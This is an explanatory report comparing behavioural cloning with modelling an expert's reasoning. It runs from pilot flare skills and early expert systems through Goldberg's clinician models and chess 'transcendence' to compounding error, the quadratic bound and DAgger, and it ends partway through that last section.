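# Copying an Expert: Behavioural Cloning Compared with Modelling the Expert's Reasoning

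## The problem of copying a skilled person

Behavioural cloning trains a machine to act like a skilled person, using examples of what the person did. An engineer records the situations the person met and the action the person took in each, and a learning program fits a rule to these records so that similar situations produce similar actions. The main alternative is to copy the person's thinking, by finding out what the person wants, believes and looks for, and building a machine that uses these to choose its actions. Behavioural cloning is now a standard method in robotics, and supervised fine-tuning, a stage of language-model training, is a form of it.

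The landing flare is a manoeuvre that experienced pilots perform well but cannot explain. Just before touchdown, the pilot of a light aircraft must level off some 10 to 20 feet above the ground. Levelling off too high or too low can mean a hard landing and a damaged aircraft. Benbassat, Abramson and Williams (2002), in *Comparative Approach to Pilot Error and Effective Landing Flare Instructions*, cite a survey in which pilots agreed that they judged height mainly by eye but could not explain how they used what they saw. Flying instructors have the same trouble, and many simply tell the student when it is about time to start flaring.

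Suppose an engineer wants a machine to land an aircraft the way a particular skilled pilot does. The engineer can record her instrument readings and how she moves the controls, or can try to find out what she is thinking.

### Recording the landing, or the thinking behind it

The pilot is the expert, the person whose decisions the machine is to copy. A recorder in her cockpit keeps a log of the observation *o* (airspeed, rate of descent, perhaps a camera's view of the runway) and the action *a* (the positions of stick and throttle) at each moment. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation, and π(a | o) is the probability of action *a* given observation *o*. The pilot has a policy in this sense even if she could not write it down. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning, which fits a function to examples with known answers, to find a policy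 that reproduces her logged actions from the logged observations. This policy is called the clone.

When the clone flies the approach alone, the flight is called a rollout. Its own actions determine the situations it faces next. If it pulls back on the stick two seconds early, it has to continue from a height and speed that the pilot would not have had. The horizon is the number of decisions in one run, so a one-minute approach at ten decisions a second has a horizon of 600.

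A log is always incomplete, and anything that influenced the pilot's action but is missing from the log is a hidden variable. For example, altimeters in light aircraft are inaccurate near the ground, so pilots rely on their eyes there, and a log of instrument readings alone would lack what they saw. Even a camera cannot record some hidden variables. Bratko (1997), in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, pointed out that an operator pursues one goal for a while and then switches to another, so the action depends on the current goal as well as on the state of the machine, and the goal exists only in the operator's brain.

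An engineer who also wants to know the pilot's goal can ask her or infer it from what she does. Getting experts to state their rules, goals or reasons is called knowledge elicitation. Both methods produce a mental-state model, which explains her actions by her goals, beliefs and planning. As a middle course, the pilot could talk while she flies, and the recorder could store her commentary between each observation and the action that followed. A record of intermediate steps like this is called a reasoning trace. People write some reasoning traces, and algorithms or language models produce others, so a trace doesn't necessarily describe the steps that led to the action.

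The engineer can therefore collect three kinds of data. The entries here are invented.

| Kind of data | An entry from the landing | What it takes to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Observation and action | 60 knots, descending at 400 feet a minute; stick slightly back | A recorder |
| Observation, reasoning and action | The same readings; "sinking too fast, the nose must come up"; stick slightly back | A recorder and a source of reasoning |
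| Stated rules and goals | "Level off at 10 to 20 feet and touch down gently near the start of the runway" | An expert who can put the skill into words |

A stated rule isn't tied to a particular moment, so it can cover a landing that nobody has flown yet. But it can also leave out most of the skill. The rule in the last row, which is close to those in flight manuals, is of little use to a student who cannot yet tell what 10 feet looks like.

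### From interviews to recordings

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers who wanted to put a specialist's skill into a computer usually built an expert system, a program that stores the specialist's knowledge as rules, gives advice and explains it on request. A "knowledge engineer" drew the rules out of the specialist, and Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, counted acquiring this knowledge among the field's important technical problems.

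*Knowledge Engineering* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) describes how MYCIN, a program that gave advice on infectious diseases, was built. A typical rule was that if the organism is a gram-negative rod, is anaerobic, came from the blood and probably entered through the gut, then it is probably a bacteroides. The program asked how certain this was on a scale of 1 to 10, and the user typed 9. For each change, the expert proposed a rule, the engineer entered it and reran old cases, and the two discussed whatever had gone wrong before the expert tried new cases. Some experts found it hard to put a certainty on a new rule unless they could compare it with similar ones, although the builders had expected them to write each rule without looking at the rest.

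Donald Michie, who ran a machine-intelligence laboratory in Edinburgh, thought the problem was more fundamental than slow tools. In a 1984 talk, published as *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (Michie, 1985), he remarked that after nearly ten years at most ten expert systems were earning money. He agreed with Feigenbaum that there was a bottleneck in transferring knowledge from the expert to the machine, and added that the more complex the skill, the larger the share of it that the expert cannot articulate. But experts do train apprentices, mostly with well-chosen examples. A program that could learn from examples would need the expert only to decide cases.

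People can learn to flare an aircraft without being told which visual cues to use. Benbassat and Abramson taught complete beginners to land a simulated Cessna. Half got the usual verbal instructions, and the other half were not told which cues to use but heard a tone at the ideal height for the flare. On five solo landings without the tone, the tone group flared about 5 feet above the best height, compared with about 18 feet for the others. The tone group also came down more softly, at 286 feet a minute compared with 448.

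For machines, Michie's main evidence was a study of soybean disease from the mid-1970s. A plant pathologist, Barry Jacobsen, stated his diagnostic rules, and a program induced its own from 307 cases, each described by 35 features. On 376 new cases, Jacobsen's rules were right 83 per cent of the time, while the program's rules made one mistake. Jacobsen improved his rules until they reached 93 per cent, then adopted the program's. The study was not quite a test of copying a person, because the 307 cases carried confirmed diagnoses. The program learned from correct answers, which may differ from what Jacobsen would have decided. By Michie's own account, only a specialist can tell the engineer which features are worth measuring, so the method still required asking an expert.

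Bloomfield, in *Capturing expertise by rule induction* (1986), doubted that using examples avoided the problem, and asked why experts who cannot state the basis of their skill should be able to pick an adequate set of examples or name all the features that matter. Bratko and Michie, in *Some comments on rule induction* (1986), replied that this was an empirical finding, not an assumption, and cited the soybean study. (Michie was a director of the company that sold the induction software under discussion, as stated in the reply.) That fairly answers whether the technique can work, but they did not address Bloomfield's other question, whether an induced rule is the rule the expert follows or only a way of accounting for the expert's competence.

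The argument for recordings is stronger where the skill is fast. Examples of riding a bicycle have to come from the behaviour of someone who can already ride, rather than from a set chosen for instruction. Michie and Camacho (1994), in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, hold that skills of real-time control are ordinarily tacit, meaning that people who have them can show them but cannot fully describe them. The early cloning papers also call such skills "subcognitive". Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, gives the remedy: instead of asking people to explain how they did the task, "we ask to be shown how".

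Sammut qualified this point by noting that the pilot of a large airliner plans a good deal consciously, because the aircraft responds slowly, whereas a fighter pilot often has no time for conscious thought. Even in fast tasks, skilled operators usually know their goals and subgoals but cannot explain the control they use to reach them. Early researchers in behavioural cloning therefore used whatever knowledge the expert could state. In a 1992 flight-simulator experiment, for example, they wrote the sequence of goals by hand and had a program learn the rest from the log.

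Bratko credits the phrase "behavioural cloning" to Michie's (1993) chapter in *Knowledge, Learning and Machine Intelligence*. Michie holds that trained experts cannot reach their tacit skills by introspection, and proposes to recover these skills from "behavioural traces" as data-derived "clones". The practice is older than the name, but accounts differ on when it began. Sammut dates the first demonstration to a 1990 pole-balancing study, while Suc and Bratko (1999) think that Donaldson probably did it first, in 1964.

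The approach is behaviourist in a limited sense. The engineer works from situations and actions, as behaviourist psychologists worked from stimuli and responses, and makes no claim about the expert's mind. The engineer need not decide whether the pilot judges by the widening of the runway or the texture of the grass, but must still assume that the observation is enough to determine the action, or nearly enough. Bratko noted that practically all studies of the time treated the log as an unordered set of examples, which is reasonable only if that assumption holds. He thought this debatable because the operator also has a goal in mind.

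The inventors of behavioural cloning were also interested in how the operator thinks. Bratko lists two aims for cloning. The first is a clone that performs the task reliably, and the second is a transparent clone from which people could read off the operator's strategy, ideally in terms of goals, subgoals and plans. A clone can achieve the first aim and miss the second completely, so it matters what a builder means by a good copy.

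### Four things a guarantee may be about

The builder of a clone might first promise action agreement: the clone chooses as the expert would in situations like those logged. This is easy to measure. The builder holds back part of the log and counts how often the clone's action differs from the pilot's. Where each policy gives a single action, the error rate is

ε = Pr[ π_clone(o) ≠ π_expert(o) ],

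where the observations *o* come from the expert's own flights.

An airline would care more about whether the clone succeeds at the task, which depends on what happens in a rollout. A small ε does not guarantee success, because the few decisions on which the clone differs from the pilot may be the important ones. Benbassat and colleagues quote an estimate that a pilot with 5,000 hours in the air has spent about eight of them flaring. A clone that never flared but matched her at all other times would agree with her for 99.84 per cent of her flying time, yet it would fly into the runway on every landing. The clone's mistakes can also take it to heights and speeds that never occurred in her flights, and ε does not measure how it behaves there. To infer success from agreement, the builder needs further assumptions about how much harm each error does and whether the clone can recover from it.

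In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* (1995), Michie describes a version of the pole-balancing task in which a player steers a cart with a pole standing on it and scores mainly by crossing the middle of the track as often as possible. A clone trained on an expert's runs hovered near the middle, as the expert did, but scored badly because it balanced the pole more steadily. The expert's wobbles and corrections had been carrying the cart back and forth across the line. Michie gives no rate of agreement for this clone, so the example illustrates the gap between imitating the expert and scoring well but doesn't measure it. He correctly attributes the failure to training the clone only to imitate, with no information about the goal of the task.

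A clone that performs well in testing may still perform poorly in new situations. It might land safely a hundred times at the pilot's home airfield and fail at one with a narrower runway or a stronger crosswind. Bratko reviewed clones that balanced poles, flew simulated aircraft and operated cranes. He reported successes in every domain, but in all of them the clones typically coped poorly when the task changed. A clone's success in testing carries over to new situations only if they resemble the tested ones in the respects its actions depend on, and the builder may not know which respects those are.

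The last promise is process match, meaning that the copy reaches its action by the same steps, or for the same reasons, as the expert. An autopilot designed from the equations of flight may handle weather that the pilot has never met, without drawing on her reasons. Process match does not ensure skilled performance either, since a student can absorb all of the pilot's reasons and still bounce the landing.

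Bratko describes a clone that succeeded without matching how the person it copied did the task. A student had learned to balance a simulated pole but could not write a program that did it. He gave a learning program two ten-second recordings of his own performance, and it produced several controllers that worked. The one Bratko examined behaved differently from the student. The student kept the force in one direction for five to eight time steps, while the clone reversed it almost as often as the simulator allowed, about five times as often as he did. Its movements looked more like those of a textbook controller derived from the physics of the pole.

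Bratko then described the same recordings in coarser terms, closer to what a person can see: whether the pole leans left or right, which way it is turning, and which way the last push went. After some tuning by hand, the resulting rules produced movements much like the student's and still worked well when the starting position or the physical parameters changed. Bratko called the result a likely reconstruction of the student's skill. The evidence supports no stronger claim, because it comes from one student, and the case for a shared strategy rests on the resemblance of the movements and on the fact that a person could carry out the strategy. Two different processes can produce the same movements, so to show that the processes match, the builder needs either evidence from outside the log or an assumption about which processes the expert could have been using.

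## Building a clone from logs, and why it can beat the person copied

In *Learning to Fly* (1992), Sammut, Hurst, Kedzier and Michie built autopilots from recordings of people flying a simulated aircraft. Bain and Sammut's *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (2001) later described the procedure in detail, including the steps people had to do for the program.

### From a log to an autopilot

Three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times. It had seven stages: take off and climb to 2,000 feet, level out and fly to a point 32,000 feet from the start, turn right to a heading of about 330 degrees, turn left to head back, line up with the runway, descend, and land. The pilots used a mouse as the control stick and keys to change the thrust and flaps. Whenever a pilot moved a control, the simulator logged an event with 15 readings of the aircraft's state (such as airspeed, altitude and compass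 heading) and the control settings. A flight could produce up to 1,000 events, and the three pilots produced about 90,000 in total.

Pilots take time to react, so each action responds to the aircraft's state a little earlier. The simulator therefore kept recent states in memory and logged each action with the state from some time before. The delay was partly guesswork. People need at least a second to respond to something sudden, but a pilot often anticipates where the aircraft will be and prepares a response. Bain and Sammut admit there is no way to know what the pilot was responding to.

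The stick data also needed cleaning. A pilot who wants to bank left pushes the stick left and then centres it again, and the simulator recorded every position on the way. These passing positions would have far outnumbered the deliberate ones, so a filter kept only the points where the stick was steady or at an extreme.

The researchers used Quinlan's C4.5 to build decision trees, each a nested series of tests on the readings that ends in an action. C4.5 could predict labels but not numbers, so they divided each control's range into bands, which they chose separately for each pilot based on how often that pilot used each setting. Badly placed bands made control too coarse or too fine, and C4.5 treated neighbouring bands as no more alike than distant ones.

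The researchers grew a separate tree for each of the four controls (elevator, rollers, thrust and flaps) in each of the seven stages, or 28 trees per pilot. They also built a separate autopilot for each pilot, because people can fly the same plan in different ways, and a mixture of two methods might not work even when each works alone. For example, one pilot may hold a steady height by adjusting the throttle, which is the preferred method, while another keeps correcting with the elevator.

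Some of the trees were very small. One pilot's elevator tree for take-off had only two tests. It held the stick level if the angle of the nose was above 4, and otherwise pulled back hard once the aircraft was moving. The autopilot delayed its actions by as long as the researchers had assumed the pilot did, so the nose kept rising past 4 and usually reached 11, close to the pilot's own figure. In the left turn, the rollers tree banked the aircraft, and the elevator tree pulled the nose up more sharply as the bank steepened. The two trees were not connected, but they produced a coordinated turn because banking changed the reading that the elevator tree tested.

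The researchers chose the size of each tree by pruning branches that rested on few examples. They pruned more each time and tested the result in the simulator, until the tree could no longer control the aircraft. This gave them the smallest tree that could still fly it, which was also the easiest to read.

People therefore supplied a good deal by hand. They defined the seven stages and the goal of each, and wrote the code that determined the current stage and when to switch to the next set of trees. They also chose the readings, the delay and the method of dividing up the controls. The program learned how to move four controls within a stage. Even this learning relied on information from outside the log, because the researchers used test flights as well as agreement with the pilot to decide how far to prune.

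### The training objective today

Most recent clones are neural networks, which can take in camera images and learn from much larger logs. If θ stands for the network's adjustable weights and the log contains observations o₁, o₂, … with actions a₁, a₂, …, training looks for the weights that maximise

J(θ) = Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | oₜ),

the total log-probability of the expert's actions. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the same objective with the sign reversed, as a loss to minimise. A network that gave probability 0.9 to what the expert did adds −0.11 to the total for that step, while one that gave it probability 0.1 adds −2.30. The objective therefore punishes confident mistakes heavily.

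Suppose a pilot met the same situation 100 times, pulled back on the stick 80 times and did nothing 20 times. If the network gives probability *p* to pulling back, these steps contribute 80 log *p* + 20 log(1 − *p*) to the log-likelihood, which is largest at *p* = 0.8. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the clone that maximises the log-likelihood matches the expert's frequencies exactly. If the pilot did nothing those 20 times because of lapses of attention, a clone that draws its actions from these probabilities will also do nothing 20 per cent of the time in that situation.

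Continuous actions are also difficult to clone because a network that outputs a single number and trains on squared error learns the average of the logged actions. If half the drivers in a log pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average action steers into the obstacle. Many recent systems avoid this by learning to turn random noise, step by step, into a plausible action, which lets them represent both routes. They are still trained to match the distribution of the expert's actions, although their loss is not literally the log-probability above.

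Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, trained networks of up to 1.2 billion parameters to play a range of 3D video games from the screen image. Their log covers more than 8,300 hours of play by experienced players, or about 600 million image-action pairs. The network predicts the eight parts of each action one after another, covering keys, mouse movement and mouse buttons. In two simple test games, the largest network did best on average. It finished a hovercraft lap in 36.8 seconds, compared with 41.1 for the smallest network. In a shooting game it scored 26.6, compared with 25.3, but that difference is well within the variation between runs.

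A weakness of the training objective showed up in a maze in the game Quake. The player has to press three red buttons to open a door, and the network often missed some of them. Yue and colleagues explain that missing a button differs only slightly from what the expert does, so training puts little weight on it. When they gave the network the written instruction to press the red button, it completed the maze much more often, although they tested each condition only five times.

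They also measured how well the largest network predicted the players' key presses as the log grew. The part of the error that more data could remove fell by about 15 per cent with each doubling of the log. More data could not bring the error below 1.111, on a scale where 1 would be perfect prediction. Some of the remaining error may come from information missing from the screen image, and some from players who do different things in the same situation.

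Cloning remains harder for robots. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) released 3,553 hours of recordings of people remotely operating a two-armed robot, covering 195 tasks in 134,806 episodes. Its comparison of network designs used an internal collection of 7,000 hours. One of the two best designs succeeded in 73.5 per cent of attempts at throwing bottles into a bin, 23.2 per cent at loading plates into a rack and 2 per cent at turning mugs the right way up. Success was also hard to predict from held-out logs. The distance between the network's actions and the logged ones was a useful guide, but the loss used in training was not, and in one case that loss got worse while the robot improved.

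Differing styles are still a problem, as they were in 1992. Allshire and colleagues found that their operators performed tasks in different ways, which made the data hard to fit. For folding a cardboard box, they recorded ten more hours under stricter instructions, but the retrained robot still reached only 24 per cent. Their recordings include an anonymous label for each operator, so a builder can train one network on everybody's data and then set it to follow one operator's style. The 1992 researchers got the same effect by building three autopilots.

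Logs also still need cleaning. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected 71,000 hours of public gaming videos in which the player's controller appears on the screen, and used a separate network to read off the button presses. A clone trained on all of it did nothing too often, so they discarded stretches in which the player was idle more than half the time. This left 40,000 hours from over 1,000 games. About 4 per cent of the button readings were wrong in tests, and the on-screen display lagged slightly behind the player, but the clone still completed tasks in many different games. After further training on a held-out game, it did better than a network trained on that game alone, by 10 per cent on average in one set of tests and by up to 52 per cent in another.

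### The clean-up effect

A clone sometimes does better than the expert it copies, which is odd if its objective rewards exact copying. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, states that an imitator is not generally meant to outperform the expert. But the autopilots of 1992 flew more smoothly than the pilots who had trained them, and the 1990 pole-balancing study had found the same. The researchers called this the clean-up effect.

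Bain and Sammut attribute the clone's advantage over the pilot to pruning. A pilot's log contains many stray actions, some from inconsistency and some from corrections after a moment of inattention. These actions have no regular connection with the readings, so a tree can reproduce each one only by growing a special branch. Pruning removes such branches and leaves the pilot's usual response.

This explanation is reasonable, but the flight experiment is not a clean test of it, because the autopilot set each control to the average of several recent values instead of applying the trees' actions directly. The averaging was meant to make the controls move smoothly, and it would have made the flight smoother even without pruning. Smoother control is also not always better. In Michie's line-crossing game, the steadier clone scored worse than the expert.

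By the 1960s, psychologists had what they needed to test whether a copy does better than the person copied. They had a task with right answers and a way to separate a person's method from their slips.

### Replacing clinicians with models of themselves

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw only each patient's profile of 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated it on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. The patients already had a clear diagnosis as psychotic or neurotic, so the ratings could be checked against it.

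For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression, which predicts the rating by multiplying each of the 11 scores by a weight and adding up the results. He fitted it using the scores and the ratings but not the diagnoses. In this report's terms, each regression is a clone with a very simple policy. The psychologists' own ratings had an average correlation of .28 with the diagnoses, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. The clones averaged .31, and 25 of the 29 did better than the psychologist they copied.

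The result also held on new patients. When Goldberg fitted each model to a seventh of the profiles and tested it on the rest, the model beat the psychologist in 79 per cent of comparisons. When each model was fitted to only a tenth, the figure was 72 per cent.

A short derivation gives the condition for a model to win. Let Yₑ be the diagnosis and Yₛ the psychologist's rating, both rescaled to have variance 1. Each splits into a part that a linear formula can predict from the scores and a remainder:

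Yₑ = Ŷₑ + eₑ  and  Yₛ = Ŷₛ + eₛ.

Four correlations describe the situation:

- Rₑ is the correlation between Yₑ and Ŷₑ, or how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnosis.
- Rₛ is the correlation between Yₛ and Ŷₛ, or how closely the psychologist keeps to a linear formula.
- G is the correlation between Ŷₑ and Ŷₛ, or how well the psychologist's formula matches the best one.
- C is the correlation between eₑ and eₛ, or how far the psychologist's departures from the formula pick up something real about the patient.

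Since the variances are 1, the predictable parts have standard deviations Rₑ and Rₛ, and the remainders have √(1 − Rₑ²) and √(1 − Rₛ²). Regression leaves each remainder uncorrelated with every linear formula of the scores, so the cross terms drop out. The correlation between rating and diagnosis is therefore

r(psychologist) = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

This is the lens model equation, in a form due to Tucker (1964). The model of the psychologist uses only Ŷₛ. Its covariance with the diagnosis is G·Rₑ·Rₛ, and dividing by its standard deviation, Rₛ, gives

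r(model) = G·Rₑ.

Subtracting one from the other, the model does better when

G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) > C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

The left side is what psychologists lose by not keeping to their own formula, and the right side is what they gain by departing from it for good reason.

For all 861 patients, the averages over the 29 psychologists were G = .68, Rₑ = .46, Rₛ = .77 and C = .08. The left side is .68 × .46 × .23 = .072, and the right side is .08 × .888 × .638 = .045. The model should therefore beat the psychologists by about .027. The actual average difference was .028, and the two differ slightly because the inputs are rounded averages. With the other values unchanged, C would have had to be above .13 for the psychologists to beat the model.

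A psychologist who consistently applied a non-linear rule would depart from the formula and have an Rₛ below 1, just as a careless one would. Many clinicians believed that the pattern of the scores mattered more than their weighted sum. But if their departures from the formula had mostly reflected such insight, C would have been larger. Even where the right rule is non-linear, a linear copy can be more accurate than the person copied. Goldberg cites an experiment in which Yntema and Torgerson (1961) trained people on a deliberately non-linear rule. One person's answers correlated .84 with the correct answers, and a linear model of that person's answers correlated .89.

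### What averaging had already removed

Goldberg also averaged the 29 psychologists' ratings for each patient and fitted a model to the averages. This time the model did slightly worse than the averages themselves.

| | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| G, match with the best formula | .68 | .72 |
| Rₑ, predictability of the diagnosis | .46 | .46 |
| Rₛ, consistency with a linear formula | .77 | .89 |
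| C, value of the departures | .08 | .13 |
| Lost through departures (left side) | .072 | .036 |
| Gained through departures (right side) | .045 | .053 |
| Correlation of ratings with diagnosis | .28 | .35 |
| Correlation of model with diagnosis | .31 | .33 |

Psychologists are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same patient, so averaging their judgments cancels most mistakes. Averaging raised consistency from .77 to .89, which left the model half as much room to improve on the judgments. The departures from a linear pattern that remained after averaging were more often right, and a linear model discards them.

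The psychologists' shared mistakes did not cancel out. A formula fitted directly to the diagnoses reached .46, though this figure is slightly inflated because Goldberg fitted and tested it on the same patients. The typical psychologist scored .18 lower, and modelling recovered .03 of that gap. Most of the rest comes from G, because the psychologists gave the 11 scores the wrong weights and the models copied those weights. Goldberg quotes a warning from Cronbach and Gleser (1965) that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a simulation of them will misuse that information too.

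The choice of psychologist to copy also mattered. The best model reached .43 and the worst .16, a much bigger gap than modelling made to any one psychologist's accuracy. But someone building a clone may have no diagnoses to check against, and Goldberg found no reliable way to identify the best judge without them. The most consistent psychologists were no more accurate than the others, and agreement with the group was not a reliable sign of accuracy either.

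Later studies mostly support the main result. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 78 papers covering 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgments. The average correlation with the right answer was .55 for the judges and .64 for linear models of them. The models' figure is probably somewhat too high, because it is the product G·Rₑ, calculated from the same cases that the researchers used to fit the models. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that only new cases can provide a real test. In Goldberg's data, the models' advantage over the judges shrank from .03 to .02 on new cases when researchers fitted each model to 86 profiles. In a sample from one clinic, it shrank from .05 to .01 when they fitted each model to only 33.

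Models had a larger advantage over judges who were inconsistent or inexperienced, and in tasks where the experimenter supplied the cues instead of leaving judges to find them. The advantage also tended to be larger in laboratory studies, where the right answer often followed a linear formula plus noise and so left nothing for judges to know that the model missed. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that experience lets judges use non-linear information that a linear model cannot capture. If so, an engineer who copies a highly skilled person with a simple model should expect the smallest improvement, and may lose some of the skill.

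A neural network can represent both the expert's non-linear skill and the expert's slips. If it is trained to the optimum of the objective above, it produces skilled actions and slips at the same rates as the expert. An engineer who wants the skill without the slips needs a further step, such as changing how the trained network selects its actions.

### Chess programs that outplay their teachers

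In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess. They trained networks of 50 million parameters on games between people on the website Lichess, excluding players rated above a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks learned to predict the written record of a game character by character, without a board or the rules. Zhang and colleagues call it "transcendence" when a network does better than everyone whose data trained it.

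They first proved that exact copying cannot achieve this under simple assumptions. Suppose that *k* experts are equally likely to have made any given decision in the log, and that expert *i* has policy fᵢ and average reward R(fᵢ). A perfectly trained network learns the average policy, f̄ = (f₁ + … + f_k)/k. Its average reward is then

R(f̄) = (R(f₁) + … + R(f_k))/k,

and an average cannot be higher than its largest member.

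The solution is a setting called temperature, which controls how a network uses its probabilities to choose an action. At temperature 1, it picks each action with the probability it assigned to that action. At lower temperatures, it picks the more likely actions more often, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one. If the network was trained on many people, picking the most likely action amounts to taking a vote among them.

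Suppose that three players each find the best move in some position 40 per cent of the time, and otherwise each makes a different mistake. The network learns a probability of 40 per cent for the best move and 20 per cent for each mistake. At temperature 1 it is exactly as good as the players, but near 0 it always plays the best move. If all three players instead make the same mistake, the network learns 40 per cent for the best move and 60 per cent for the mistake, and near temperature 0 it always plays the mistake. Lowering the temperature therefore removes mistakes that people make separately, but can make a shared mistake more frequent.

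Zhang and colleagues proved that even a network trained on a single expert, who usually acts correctly but sometimes picks an action at random, will beat that expert if the network's temperature is low enough. The clean-up effect has a similar explanation, except that pruning removes the errors instead of low temperature.

In the chess experiment, the networks trained only on games by players rated below 1000 and below 1300 reached ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500 when the temperature was near 0. A chess engine evaluated 100 games by the below-1000 network and found that lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning from 37.8 to almost 40 per cent on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. This suggests that the network improved mainly by avoiding blunders in a small number of positions where they would have sharply reduced its chance of winning, rather than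 by playing every move a little better.

The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think its data were too uniform. In common positions, these players varied less in their choices than players in the groups with lower limits, so a vote had fewer individual errors to remove. They suggest that a player rated 1000 can be seen as a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player cannot be seen as a 2000 player who does the same. The explanation fits the theory, but it rests on three networks. The two networks that surpassed their players also reached about the same rating despite their different limits, which could mean that networks of this size cannot learn to play much better from game records alone.

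Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, followed this up in a setting where they could control the errors. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, then simulated experts who each had some of the facts right and random errors in place of the rest. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on paragraphs written from these experts' beliefs. With 100 experts who were each right about 20 per cent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed near that of the experts.

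Random, independent errors are a generous assumption, and Abreu and colleagues accept that people who are not experts on a subject often share the same misconceptions about it. A model can still do better than each of its sources if people write more about what they know well. For two experts, *a* and *b*, the condition is that

E[(r_a − r_b)·(g_a − g_b)] > 0,

where r_a and r_b measure how well each of them answers a given question, and g_a and g_b are the shares of the data on that question that come from each. If lawyers write most of the text about law and doctors most of the text about medicine, a model that copies the usual answer on each subject will know more than either. A model may also combine facts that no single source had together, for example by learning from one person where someone works and from another where that employer is based.

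All of these routes work only if somebody in the data got the relevant facts right. Cloning can remove a person's inconsistency and pool what many people know, but if everyone in the data makes the same mistake, a clone that fits the log well will repeat it. Goldberg could tell that the psychologists were weighting the scores wrongly only because he had the diagnoses, which the models had never used.

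## What agreement with the expert guarantees once the clone acts alone

Goldberg's models rated one patient at a time, and a bad rating had no effect on which patient came next. But when the clone acts alone, one mistake can lead it into situations missing from the log, where it is more likely to make another. Researchers call this compounding error.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, used two video games to show how clones fail in situations that the expert's data barely covers. In Super Tux Kart, a person drove laps of a track that floats in space, and a clone that learned from those laps to steer from the game's image kept falling off. More laps from the person did not help, because they were nearly identical and taught the clone little about recovering from its mistakes. In Super Mario Bros.,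 the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The clone often got stuck right against an obstacle because the log contained no jump from that position.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how badly a clone with a given error rate can perform. Suppose a run lasts H steps, each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the clone disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the steps in the expert's own runs. For simplicity, assume both policies give a single action in each situation.

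Imagine the expert and the clone starting from the same place with the same luck, such as the same gusts of wind. Until their first disagreement they meet the same situations, take the same actions and pay the same costs. If εₜ is the chance that they disagree at step t in the situations the expert meets, then the chance that they disagree for the first time at step t is at most εₜ. After that, the log gives no information about what the clone will do. In the worst case it pays 1 at every remaining step while the expert pays nothing, and there are at most H such steps. The average of the εₜ is ε, so they add up to Hε. Writing J for the expected total cost of a run,

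J(clone) − J(expert) ≤ H·(ε₁ + … + ε_H) = H²ε.

With an error rate of ε = 0.001 and H = 100 steps, the bound on the clone's excess cost is H²ε = 10, and the highest possible total cost is 100. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the excess would be Hε = 0.1. Doubling the number of steps quadruples the bound but only doubles Hε.

Some tasks are this unforgiving. One example is a button-pressing game, slightly adapted here from *Imitation Learning*, a set of lecture notes (Vodrahalli, 2017). Each round, a screen shows 0 or 1 and the player presses a button marked 0 or 1. In the first round, the correct button is the one shown. After that, the correct button is the same as in the previous round if the screen shows 0, and the other one if it shows 1. The expert never makes a mistake, so in the log the previous correct button is always the one the expert just pressed,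 and the clone learns to rely on its own last press. After one mistake, the clone applies a correct rule to the wrong previous button and gets every round wrong until a second mistake puts it back on track.

If the clone slips with probability ε in each round, the chance that it is wrong in round t is (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵗ)/2, which is close to εt at first. Summing this over 100 rounds with ε = 0.001 gives 4.7 expected mistakes, about half the bound and 47 times the naive figure. Ross and Bagnell's bound therefore has the right form for the worst case, and no proof that uses only ε and H can replace H² with something that grows more slowly.

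In many tasks, mistakes do less damage because a good operator can recover from them. Ross and colleagues let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For an aircraft, u is small at 2,000 feet but large during the flare. The bound on the clone's cost comes from comparing a series of runs. The expert takes every action in the first run, the clone takes the first action in the second run, the first two in the third, and so on. Each new run replaces one more of the expert's actions with the clone's, which adds at most u when the two differ. In the last run the clone takes all H actions, and the total excess cost is at most uHε.

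This is linear in the horizon, but ε now means the error rate in the situations the clone itself reaches. We cannot measure that rate from a log of the expert's runs. Even if the expert can recover from any mistake, this does not help the clone when its training data contain no examples of recovery.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to lower the error rate in the clone's own situations. It works like this:

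1. The expert performs the task, and the engineer trains a first clone on the log.
2. The clone performs the task, and a recorder stores the situations it reaches.
3. The expert says what action would have been right in each of them.
4. The engineer adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new clone on everything.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the engineer keeps the clone that does best in testing.

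In early rounds, the expert can also take some of the actions during the clone's runs. This stops a poor first clone from filling the data with situations a better clone would never reach.

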